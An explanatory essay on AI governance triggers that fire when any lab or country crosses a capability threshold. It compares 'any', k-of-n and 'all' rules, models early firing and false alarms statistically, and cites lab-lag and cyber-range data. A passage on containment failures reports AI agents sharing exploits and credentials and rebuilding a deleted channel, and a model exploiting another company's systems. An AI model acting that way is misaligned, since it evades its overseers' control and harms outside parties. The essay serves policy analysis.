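# Why AI policy triggers that any lab or any country can set off fire early

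## What an "any lab or any country" trigger says

In AI policy, a trigger is a rule that requires a stated response once a stated condition is met. Company safety policies, laws and treaty proposals all contain triggers. They appeal because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree beforehand on what to do if it reaches a certain point. Many triggers take effect as soon as any lab, country or AI system crosses a line. Such a trigger fires sooner than one that covers only a single typical lab, and it is more likely to fire because of a measurement error, largely because each additional actor adds another chance of an early crossing or a false reading.

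*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), for example, proposes that all developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) stop certain work whenever any of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model. They would resume only after analysing the capability and taking adequate precautions. Like any trigger, this rule has five parts.

Its population, meaning the labs, countries, models or deployments that can set off the trigger, is the frontier models of the participating developers. A model is included if, among other things, its capability is close to the average of the best existing models, so the population changes as those models improve.

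The trigger is based on performance on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can, for instance, find software vulnerabilities or help to develop a biological weapon. Other rules use different measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three options. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities are a better proxy but harder to test. Estimates of risk itself would be ideal in principle but are still highly unreliable.

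The threshold is the result at which a model "fails". Alaga and Schuett do not specify it and consider it among the most difficult parts of their scheme. The threshold should be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but a high threshold lets some dangerous models pass.

Someone also has to judge whether a model has failed. This could be the developer, an outside auditor or a regulator. In one version of the scheme, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any model fails. The choice matters because a judge who would bear the burden of the response has a reason not to find a failure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI company Anthropic had an incentive under its earlier safety policy not to declare that a higher threshold had been reached, because reaching it would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

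The final step is the response, in which the developer of the failing model stops training it. The other developers, even those whose own models have not crossed any threshold, stop building and deploying similar models, restrict access to similar ones already in use, and hold back related research.

That last feature distinguishes the scheme from a similar rule in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). That figure is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue against the classification, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported. Any provider in the world might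 cross the threshold, but the extra duties fall only on the one that does, so the Act in effect sets a separate trigger for each provider.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

Most current triggers derive from the if-then commitment, an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped the evaluation organisation METR develop in 2023. He explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X (the tripwire), then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary.

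In the primer's worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious actor so well that the actor has a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

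Karnofsky acknowledged that tests can be a poor measure of whether a model has reached a tripwire. A model may look harmless because the testers failed to draw out its full ability, or dangerous because it had memorised similar tasks during training. The tests are also usually easier than the real task. A commitment can therefore include a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before anyone can show that it has been reached.

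*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing tripwires. The capability should have a plausible route to very large harm, meaning at least a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. It should be one that might emerge fairly soon, and the safeguards against it should be hard enough to prepare that they need a commitment in advance. Its description should be precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. The paper's six candidates include help for novices with chemical or biological weapons, much faster discovery of serious software vulnerabilities, and the automation of AI research.

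In the worked example each developer answers for its own models. An "any lab" trigger keeps the if-then form and widens the population.

Companies took up the single-developer version quickly. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published safety policies by March 2025, of which nine contained capability thresholds and seven stated conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some citing what competitors do. Interest has moved towards collective rules. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter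 than people AI can get* (2026), labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards before each step up.

### "Any", "all" and the rules between them

A rule that covers several actors must specify how many of them have to meet its condition. An "any" trigger fires when at least one actor does, and an "all" trigger fires only when every actor does. A k-of-n trigger falls between these and fires when at least k of the n actors meet the condition. A named-actor trigger depends only on whether one specified lab or country meets it.

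Suppose five labs, A to E, cross the same capability threshold in March 2027, October 2027, June 2028, May 2029 and January 2031. If tests detect each crossing accurately and immediately, the date the trigger fires depends only on the type of rule.

| Trigger | Lab whose crossing fires it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Any" | A | March 2027 |
| 2-of-5 | B | October 2027 |
| 3-of-5 | C | June 2028 |
| Named actor: lab D | D | May 2029 |
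| "All" | E | January 2031 |

The dates in the first and last rows are nearly four years apart, though the labs and the threshold are the same throughout. Adding a sixth lab can make the "any" date earlier but never later, and the "all" date later but never earlier, so whoever chooses the labs has some control over the date. The 2026 post *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* sketches a conditional pledge for researchers and proposes counting seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Under that proposal, an eighth lab could race ahead without being counted.

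Some rules are "all" rules, which take effect only when every party meets a condition, but that condition is usually agreeing to act rather than reaching some capability. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each expressed support for the option of a pause. Each wants the pause to take effect only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. A single refusal can prevent such a rule from firing. The proposals also don't specify what would set off the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

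A short formula shows how much the choice of rule matters. Let each of n labs have the same chance p of meeting the condition during some period, and let the labs be independent, so that one lab's result carries no information about another's. A given lab stays below the line with probability 1 − p, and all n stay below it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one meets the condition, and so that an "any" trigger fires, is

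1 − (1 − p)^n.

If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of meeting the condition, the chance that an "any" trigger fires is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The chance is about 8% for a trigger that requires at least two of the five labs, and one in 100,000 for a trigger that requires all of them. Real labs are not independent, because they use similar methods and learn from one another. This dependence lowers the chance for an "any" trigger and raises it for an "all" trigger.

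### Two senses of "early"

The formula holds whether p is the chance that a lab crosses the threshold or the chance that a test wrongly reports that it has. So the complaint that an "any" trigger "fires early" can mean either that a lab really crossed early or that a test gave a false alarm.

Firing early can mean that the first lab or country truly passes the threshold well before the typical one does. In the invented example, lab A crosses 15 months before lab C, the middle lab. The rule is set off by the first lab to cross, so this gap doesn't mean anyone has made a mistake. The size of the gap depends on how widely the labs are spread.

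It can also mean that the rule fires on a false crossing, where a system measures above the threshold without having truly passed it. Each further test adds another chance of this error. Suppose a model from lab D does well on a weapons test in January 2027 because the answers had leaked into its training data. The "any" trigger then fires two months before any lab has the capability and 28 months before D has it.

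Better tests, or a second test before anyone acts, would deal with lab D's false result but not with lab A's lead. Changing the trigger from "any" to 3-of-5 keeps that lead from setting it off early and also protects against a lone false result, but it leaves 15 months in which at least one lab has the capability and the rule isn't triggered. Crossings that no test or report detects make the trigger fire late. If A's testers never draw out the model's full ability, the "any" trigger doesn't fire until B crosses.

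Whether March 2027 is early depends on what it is compared with. If a single model that could guide a novice through building a weapon is the danger, the danger begins when the first lab has such a model. The "any" rule then fires on time, and the 3-of-5 rule fires late. If the danger begins only once most labs have the capability, the "any" rule fires more than a year early. For Labs B to E, the rule is early by design, because they must pause before their own models have crossed any threshold. Alaga and Schuett defend this on the ground that similar models elsewhere may be about to gain the same capability. This defence is reasonable when the models really are similar, but Alaga and Schuett leave the question of how to measure similarity to later research.

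Karnofsky's buffer is another deliberate source of early responses. A company that responds when a tripwire is near accepts that it will respond to some models that would have proved harmless.

### Conditions written after the fact

The 2025 post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* is a hard case for all of these distinctions. Its author imagines a commitment that someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development and work out safeguards if an AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or has some degree of agentic capability, meaning it can act towards goals on its own. The author writes that AI models have now "done or nearly-done all of those things", and concludes that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have fully implemented them.

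On one reading, the conditions were too easy to meet. They cover every AI model anywhere, under any test any researcher builds, and some researchers build tests specifically to provoke deception or escape. With that many tries, a small chance per try is enough. "Some degree" of agency sets almost no threshold, and the rule doesn't specify who judges whether the conditions are met. It would also fail Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire, since none of the three conditions comes with a route to large-scale damage or a test hard enough to settle the matter. The author also chose the conditions in 2025, already knowing what models had done. Someone actually writing in 2020 who expected to be held to the result might have asked for much more than a toy example.

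The other reading is that the conditions were met and everyone carried on. The author anticipates the objection that models have not quite reached these milestones, and concedes in a footnote that one system technically fell short. The author replies that a system should be restricted when it looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof. But if the condition is that a model looks deceptive, then a model that looks deceptive has met it even if it isn't deceptive, and a false crossing becomes almost impossible. An error would more likely lie in assuming that a model that meets the condition is dangerous than in measuring whether it meets the condition.

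Later events favour the second reading on at least one of the three conditions. By August 2026, containment failures were no longer confined to toy settings. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's agents had used an internal software system as a message board for sharing exploits and credentials, and had rebuilt the board by another method after the company deleted it. Meta disclosed that a model which had gained internet access through a testing error then exploited a vulnerability at another company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* distinguishes indicators, behaviours that would be worrying if observed, from indications, documented evidence that those behaviours occur in practice. A 2020 commitment that treated a toy escape as a warning of real ones would have been right about where things were heading. But Ciaran Martin, the founding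 head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that people were lumping together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, whereas a testing error gave Meta's model its access. An "any" trigger with a loosely worded condition would treat the two incidents the same.

The readings conflict less than they seem to, because much of the trouble lies in the response. Signs of deception in a contrived test are a good reason to investigate but a weak reason to halt an industry. There is still some disagreement about how much evidence a halt should need, and Anthropic has faced a version of this question. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biological risk, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes do not show that the risk is high. It applied stricter safeguards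 in May 2025 as a precaution. Karnofsky, by then at the company, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line", and that a company which paused alone inside the grey zone would mostly appear to be crying wolf. Under the retroactive commitments, a company would pause on entering that zone, when it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. Waiting for evidence that the risk is high has a practical drawback. Anthropic supported a long laboratory study to settle the biological question, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

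## Why the first lab crosses well before the typical one

Better tests might settle cases like Anthropic's, but even if measurement were perfect and every crossing were known the same day, the first of several labs would still cross well before a typical one, just as the winner of a race finishes well ahead of the average runner. The lead depends mainly on how much the labs' crossing dates differ, and less than one might expect on how many labs there are.

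### The earliest of several dates

Let T be the month, counted from today, in which a lab truly crosses the threshold. Nobody knows T in advance, so it has a probability distribution. The survival function S(t) is the chance that the lab has still not crossed by month t. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as time passes. If n labs are independent and share the same S, the chance that none of them has crossed by month t is S(t)^n. By the earlier formula for an "any" trigger, with p = 1 − S(t), the chance that at least one has crossed is

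1 − S(t)^n.

By the date a typical lab has an even chance of having crossed, the chance that none of ten such labs has crossed is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand.

The smallest of a set of numbers is minus the largest of their negatives, so any result about the highest of n scores also holds for the earliest of n dates, with the sign reversed. Also, if scores never fall, some lab has crossed the threshold by month t exactly when the highest score in month t is at or above it. A rule about "the most capable model" is therefore equivalent to a rule about "any lab".

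The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If all labs improve steadily at that rate, a lab 7 points above the average reaches any given score six months before the average lab does.

The average date of the first crossing is the area under S(t)^n, because the average of any date that cannot fall before month 0 equals the area under its survival curve. The easiest case is the exponential distribution, in which a lab that has not yet crossed has the same chance of crossing every month. If each lab's mean is m months, then S(t) = e^(−t/m) and S(t)^n = e^(−nt/m), which is the survival function of an exponential distribution with mean m/n. With five labs that each have a mean of 60 months, the first crossing comes in month 12 on average,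 and with ten such labs it comes in month 6.

A constant monthly chance suits accidents better than research, because a lab that is nearly there is more likely to cross next month than one that has just started. For labs that use similar methods and cluster around some expected date, the normal distribution (the bell curve) is a better first guess. It has no formula as simple as m/n for the first crossing, but numerical integration gives the average. The first crossing comes 0.85 standard deviations before the mean date with three labs, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and 1.87 with twenty.

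Suppose ten labs have an average crossing date of January 2030, with a standard deviation of six months. The first crossing then comes about nine months before the average, around the end of March 2029. Doubling the number of labs to twenty brings it forward by only another two months, while doubling the spread to a year brings it forward by another nine. But under the exponential distribution, each doubling of the number of labs halves the wait. A drafter who wants to know how early an "any" rule will fire should therefore put more effort into estimating the spread than counting small labs.

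The normal curve becomes unreliable when the threshold is close. It has no earliest date, so it can put the first of ten crossings in the past even though no lab has crossed yet. For a threshold only a few months away, the calculation has to take into account that every lab is still below it.

### The wait for a second lab

A trigger that requires two labs fires later than an "any" trigger by the gap between the first and second crossings. A thought experiment gives the average length of this gap. Pick one of the n labs at random and remove it. With chance 1/n it was the leader, and the first crossing slips to the date of the lab that would have come second. Otherwise the first crossing stays where it was. Removing a lab therefore delays the first crossing by 1/n of the gap on average, which means that

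average gap = n × (average first crossing with n − 1 labs − average first crossing with n labs).

If n labs have exponential crossing dates with mean m, the average gap between the first and second crossings is n × (m/(n − 1) − m/n) = m/(n − 1). The five labs with a mean of 60 months have their first crossing after 12 months on average and their second 15 months later. For normal dates, the first of nine labs crosses an average of 1.485 standard deviations before the mean, and the first of ten crosses 1.539 before it. Multiplying the difference by ten gives an average gap of about 0.54 standard deviations between the first and second of ten labs. The results below use a six-month standard deviation.

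| Number of labs | First crossing before the average date | Wait from first to second crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1 months | 5.1 months |
| 5 | 7.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 10 | 9.2 months | 3.2 months |
| 20 | 11.2 months | 2.8 months |

With three labs, the second to cross is also the middle one, so the gap between the first and second crossings is the first lab's whole lead over the typical lab. As labs are added, the first crossing moves earlier and the second follows it more closely. With ten labs, a rule that waits for the second lab to cross still fires about six months before the average crossing date.

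### One lab far ahead

The table assumes all the labs have the same prospects. Suppose instead that one lab is likely to cross around month 12 and nine others around month 36, each with a standard deviation of six months. The chance that any of the nine crosses before the leader is about 2%. Together they bring the average first crossing forward by less than two days, and adding more labs like them would barely change that average.

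The formula for identical labs predicts the first crossing seven months too late here. The ten labs have an average date of about month 34 and an overall standard deviation of a little over nine months, which gives a predicted first crossing around month 19. The leader is nearly two years ahead of the average lab mostly because of its own position rather than the number of competitors. The wait for a second lab is about 15 months, compared with three months in the table.

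In this situation, a rule that any lab can trigger works almost exactly like a rule that names the leading lab. The nine labs behind it can still cause false alarms, but they hardly affect the date of the first true crossing.

Recent AI development looks only partly like this. On Epoch AI's index, Google took the lead from OpenAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back with o3 on 16 April. This 16-day gap suggests that at least two labs are close enough to the front for the number of contenders to matter. Labs further back, which may be most of them, do little to make the first crossing earlier.

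### Uncertainty that all labs share

Forecasts of AI capabilities are often uncertain by years, but most of that uncertainty is about the speed of the entire field and doesn't belong in the formula. If a training method fails to scale or chips become scarce, every lab is late.

Each lab's crossing date can be split into a common part, which depends on the progress of the field, and the lab's own deviation from it. The earliest date is the common part plus the lowest deviation. The average date includes the same common part, so the gap between the earliest and average dates depends only on the deviations.

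Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation for any one lab's date is 24 months, but the part specific to each lab has a standard deviation of only six. Treating the labs as independent would put the first of ten 37 months before the average. The correct lead is nine months. In general, if the dates of any two labs have correlation ρ and each has standard deviation σ, the lead for ten labs is 1.54 × σ × √(1 − ρ). Here ρ is about 0.94, so √(1 − ρ) is about a quarter, and the correct lead is about a quarter of 37 months.

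The chance that the trigger has fired by a given date also depends heavily on how much uncertainty the labs share. If each of ten labs has a 10% chance of crossing by some date, the chance that at least one does is 65% if they are independent, but about 18% with the mostly shared uncertainty in this example. A wide range of possible dates is therefore not evidence that an "any" trigger will fire long before a typical lab crosses.

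### Forecasts for a typical lab and for the best one

A forecast of when a typical lab will cross can be badly wrong for a rule that any lab can trigger. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects a typical lab to cross in January 2030, and a government times its preparations for an "any lab" rule to that date. With ten labs and a six-month spread, the rule will probably fire in spring 2029, long before the government is ready.

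It is easy to make the opposite mistake and predict the first crossing too early, because many published trends already follow the leading labs. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how quickly models are becoming able to complete longer cyber tasks. It fits a curve to the most capable models available at each date, which gives a doubling time of 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, before two models exceeded the trend. A date read off this curve is already a date for the first lab. Subtracting a nine-month lead from it would count the lead twice, and anyone planning for a typical lab would need to add a lag instead.

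Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, forecasts the right quantity for an "any lab" rule, which is the longest "time horizon" of any model by the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes about half the time. Cotra's median in January was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Even a forecast of the right quantity can misjudge how fast the frontier will move, and by March this one already looked much too conservative to Cotra. Claude Opus 4.6 then had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, although the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

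### How far apart labs have been

Epoch AI's index can be used to compare labs on the same threshold. The table uses the release dates in Epoch AI's data for six labs that had reached a score of 150 by the end of April 2026.

| Lab | First model to reach 150 | Release date | Months after OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.4 |
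| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |

OpenAI crossed the threshold 5.7 months before the average of the six labs and 3.4 months before Google. The standard deviation of the dates is also 3.4 months. If six labs' dates were normally distributed with that spread, the first lab would cross 4.3 months before the mean on average, so OpenAI's lead over the average was somewhat longer than the number of labs alone would produce. With only one threshold and six labs, the comparison shows little more than that the formula gives the right order of magnitude.

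The figures probably understate the first lab's lead over a typical lab, because they leave out labs that had not yet reached 150. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, for instance, scored 149.94 in April. The individual dates are also sensitive to the exact threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.89 in November 2025, so a threshold 0.2 points lower would have made Anthropic's crossing more than two months earlier.

Release dates also add some unevenness, because a lab that has the capability may not show it until its next model comes out. R&D World, a trade magazine, cites a tracker that put the median time between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. Shorter intervals make release dates a better guide to when a lab crossed.

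Most other published lags compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. At 14 points a year, 8 points would correspond to about seven months, so one figure cannot be used in place of the other. A sudden jump by the leader widens the gap in points at once, but the gap in months grows only as time passes. The lag in months is more useful for estimating when a trigger will fire.

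The lag also varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was about seven months. All of these figures measure the time between the first closed lab to reach a level and the first open-weight lab to reach it. The average lab in either group will be further behind.

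A lag of months can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. At that pace, a nine-month lag is about two and a half doublings, so when the first of ten labs crosses, its model can complete tasks roughly six times as long as the average lab's model can. The second lab to cross is about three months behind, and its model can complete tasks a little more than half as long as the leader's can.

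Faster doubling also means that labs the same distance apart in ability cross a given threshold closer together in time. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so a lab two doublings behind the leader would have crossed a threshold just over a year after it. At 3.6 months per doubling, the gap is about seven months.

These conversions depend on how well time horizons measure ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But the added difficulty is nearly constant outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, so the problem is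 smaller for leading models, whose horizons are now many hours long.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would move the date of a crossing by more than four months, but it would move every lab's date by about the same amount and leave the gaps between labs intact.

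### Which labs' models have solved AISI's cyber range

AISI's cyber ranges provide a more concrete threshold. A range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to it.

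Anthropic crossed this line first. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed the range in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower". This improvement came without a new model release, so anyone tracking only release dates can miss a crossing.

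OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the model also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The Decoder describes it as the second model to complete the range. Going by the announcement and release dates, the second lab followed the first by 16 days. If ten labs had independent dates with a six-month spread, a gap that short would occur about one time in eight, so the result is compatible with the three-month average in the table. But it also shows that a second lab may cross with little warning after the first.

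Dates for other labs are less certain. AISI's April comparison on this range covered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it gives no date for Google, Meta or xAI. Among open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. Aspen Digital reports that in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was significantly below the leading models.

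Moonshot may have been the next lab to reach this level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three newer ranges with stronger security, where Moonshot's October model matched one that Anthropic had released in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro can probably also complete the older, less secure network. If so, Moonshot reached this level no later than October, about six months after Anthropic.

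In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models generally lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Much of that drop could come from faster progress at the frontier rather than from open-weight models catching up. AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. With that change, the lag of a developer that stayed the same number of doublings behind would shrink from six to ten months to between three and a half and six.

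The gap between labs on AISI's hardest range is still unknown. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models completed the range in every finished run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI also reports that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed it, although Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. These results would already have set off a rule that required two models to cross, but not one that required two labs.

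### From one model to measures for several labs

Mythos Preview is also a real case of one lab's model helping to bring about measures that apply to several labs. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. R&D World reports that the arrangement is voluntary and that a classified benchmark of cyber capability determines which models it covers. Any developer's model can qualify, but each developer's involvement depends on its own model. The order is therefore closer to the EU's trigger, which applies to each provider separately, than to a pause that one lab's result imposes on all labs.

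There is reasonable evidence that Mythos contributed to the order. According to R&D World, the launch of more powerful models "rattled Washington" and informed both the order and a national security memorandum from the same week. Anthropic had limited Mythos to approved partners, about 50 of which used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws that nobody had known about. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. David Sacks, who had tried to stop the order, said it was meant only for models with a step-change in cyber capability, and gave Mythos as an example.

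The link is weaker evidence of what a first crossing does on its own. R&D World refers to several models, and the passage it quotes from the order mentions "advanced AI capabilities" in general. Trump signed the order 40 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. By then two labs had models that could complete The Last Ones, so the timing fits a response to either the first crossing or the second.

The response was not automatic either. Trump called off an earlier signing because the order might be too burdensome, then signed a version that cut the review period from 90 days to 30. No threshold was in force when Anthropic announced Mythos, and the government chose a condition only after seeing what the model could do. The order came eight weeks after the announcement, three and a half times as long as OpenAI took to release a model that could complete the same range.

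## Why more tests produce more false crossings

Mythos Preview really did complete the range, but an "any" trigger can also fire on a false crossing. The error can come from any lab, kind of test or release the trigger covers, so a false alarm can be likely even when each test is quite accurate. Particle physicists face the same problem when they search for new particles, and they have ways to measure and correct for it.

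### The look-elsewhere effect in physics

Physicists looking for a new particle often don't know its mass. They count collision events at each possible mass and look for a bump, an excess over what known processes would produce. Chance can also produce bumps, so they calculate a p-value, the probability of a bump at least that large if no new particle exists. They usually express it in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which a normally distributed quantity would have to exceed its average to be equally unlikely. Three sigma corresponds to about 1 in 740, and five sigma, the usual standard for a discovery, to about 1 in 3.5 million.

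Those probabilities hold only for a mass chosen in advance. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) distinguish the local p-value from the global one. The local p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a bump at least as strong as the observed one at the same mass, and the global p-value is the probability that it would do so anywhere in the range searched. The global p-value is larger because chance could produce a bump at any of the masses searched. This increase is called the look-elsewhere effect, and its size is measured by the trials factor, which is the global p-value divided by the local one.

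In 2012 ATLAS, one of the two experiments that discovered the Higgs boson, found a local excess of 5.9 sigma. Accounting for the whole range of masses it had searched lowered the significance to 5.1 sigma. The probability that chance alone would produce such an excess rose from about 1.8 in a billion to about 170 in a billion, an increase, called the trials factor, of roughly 100 times. The result still counted as a discovery after the correction because the local excess was so significant.

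The trials factor differs from the number of masses examined because neighbouring masses share many of the same events. Physicists can find it by simulating experiments that contain no new particle and counting how often a bump appears at any mass, but at five sigma this takes about ten million simulations. In *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, Gross and Vitells (2010) proposed a method that needs only a small number. They plot the strength of the excess against mass in each simulation and count how often the curve rises through a low level, then use a formula to predict how often it would rise through a much higher one.

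In Gross and Vitells's example, 100 simulations gave an average of 4.34 rises through the low level. The formula then gives an average of about 0.00002 rises through the five-sigma level, which implies a trials factor of about 37. They compared the method's predictions with about a million simulations and found excellent agreement for strong excesses. The trials factor grows with the strength of the excess and with the effective number of independent regions in the search.

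The size of the correction also depends on what counts as "elsewhere". Grosso and colleagues point out that a three-sigma excess may be noteworthy to a graduate student running one analysis but unremarkable to the head of an experiment that runs hundreds. Physicists usually correct only for the range of the analysis they are publishing and rely on the five-sigma standard to allow for the rest. A drafter of an AI trigger has less choice, because "elsewhere" is every test that could set the trigger off, including tests at other companies that the people running any one test may never hear about.

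### 120 tests a year

Suppose an "any" trigger covers six labs, each lab releases five models a year, and testers examine each model in four risk areas, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 tests a year. Suppose also that no model has truly crossed a threshold, that each test has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting that one has, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false crossing in a year is

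1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70%.

The trials factor is therefore about 70, and false crossings average 1.2 a year. If the rule covered only one lab, it would depend on 20 tests a year, and the chance of at least one false crossing in a year would be 18%. Each lab could truthfully report that its tests are 99% accurate even if the rule as a whole fired falsely in most years.

The 1% error rate is an illustration, and real rates will differ between tests. A model far below the threshold is much less likely to pass because of random error, although leaked answers could still make it pass. When tests share questions or methods, their errors also tend to coincide, so the effective number of tries is smaller than 120.

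### Raising the bar for every test

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, each of the 120 tests can have an error rate of at most 0.05/120, or 1 in 2,400. The correction works because the chance of at least one false alarm can't be greater than the sum of the tests' separate chances. This is true however the errors are related, so the drafter doesn't need to know how much the tests overlap.

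The Bonferroni correction also makes the trigger harder to set off when a model really has crossed the threshold. A test score has a standard error, the typical size of its random error. Suppose the bar, the score that counts as a crossing, is set far enough above the threshold that a model exactly at the threshold rarely reaches it. If the errors follow a bell curve, an error rate of 1% puts the bar 2.3 standard errors above the threshold, and the correction raises it to 3.3. A model whose true ability is three standard errors above the threshold has a 75% chance of reaching the lower bar but only a 37% chance of reaching the higher one.

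When tests overlap heavily, much of this loss is unnecessary. Ten near-copies of one test are only a little more likely to produce an error than one test is, but the Bonferroni correction still divides the allowed error rate for each test by ten.

### Several fairly strong results at once

Bonferroni looks only at the strongest result. If five labs' models all did suspiciously well on the same day, and none quite reached the corrected bar, the trigger would stay silent. The Simes procedure takes such a cluster into account. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and concludes that at least one model has crossed if, for any i, the i-th smallest is no larger than

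i × 0.05/m.

With 120 tests, the trigger fires if the smallest p-value is below about 0.0004, as under Bonferroni. It also fires if five p-values are 0.002, because the limit for the fifth smallest is 0.0021. If the tests are independent and no model has crossed, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. It stays at or below 5% under some common forms of positive dependence. The procedure doesn't identify which model has crossed, but an "any" trigger with a collective response can fire without that information.

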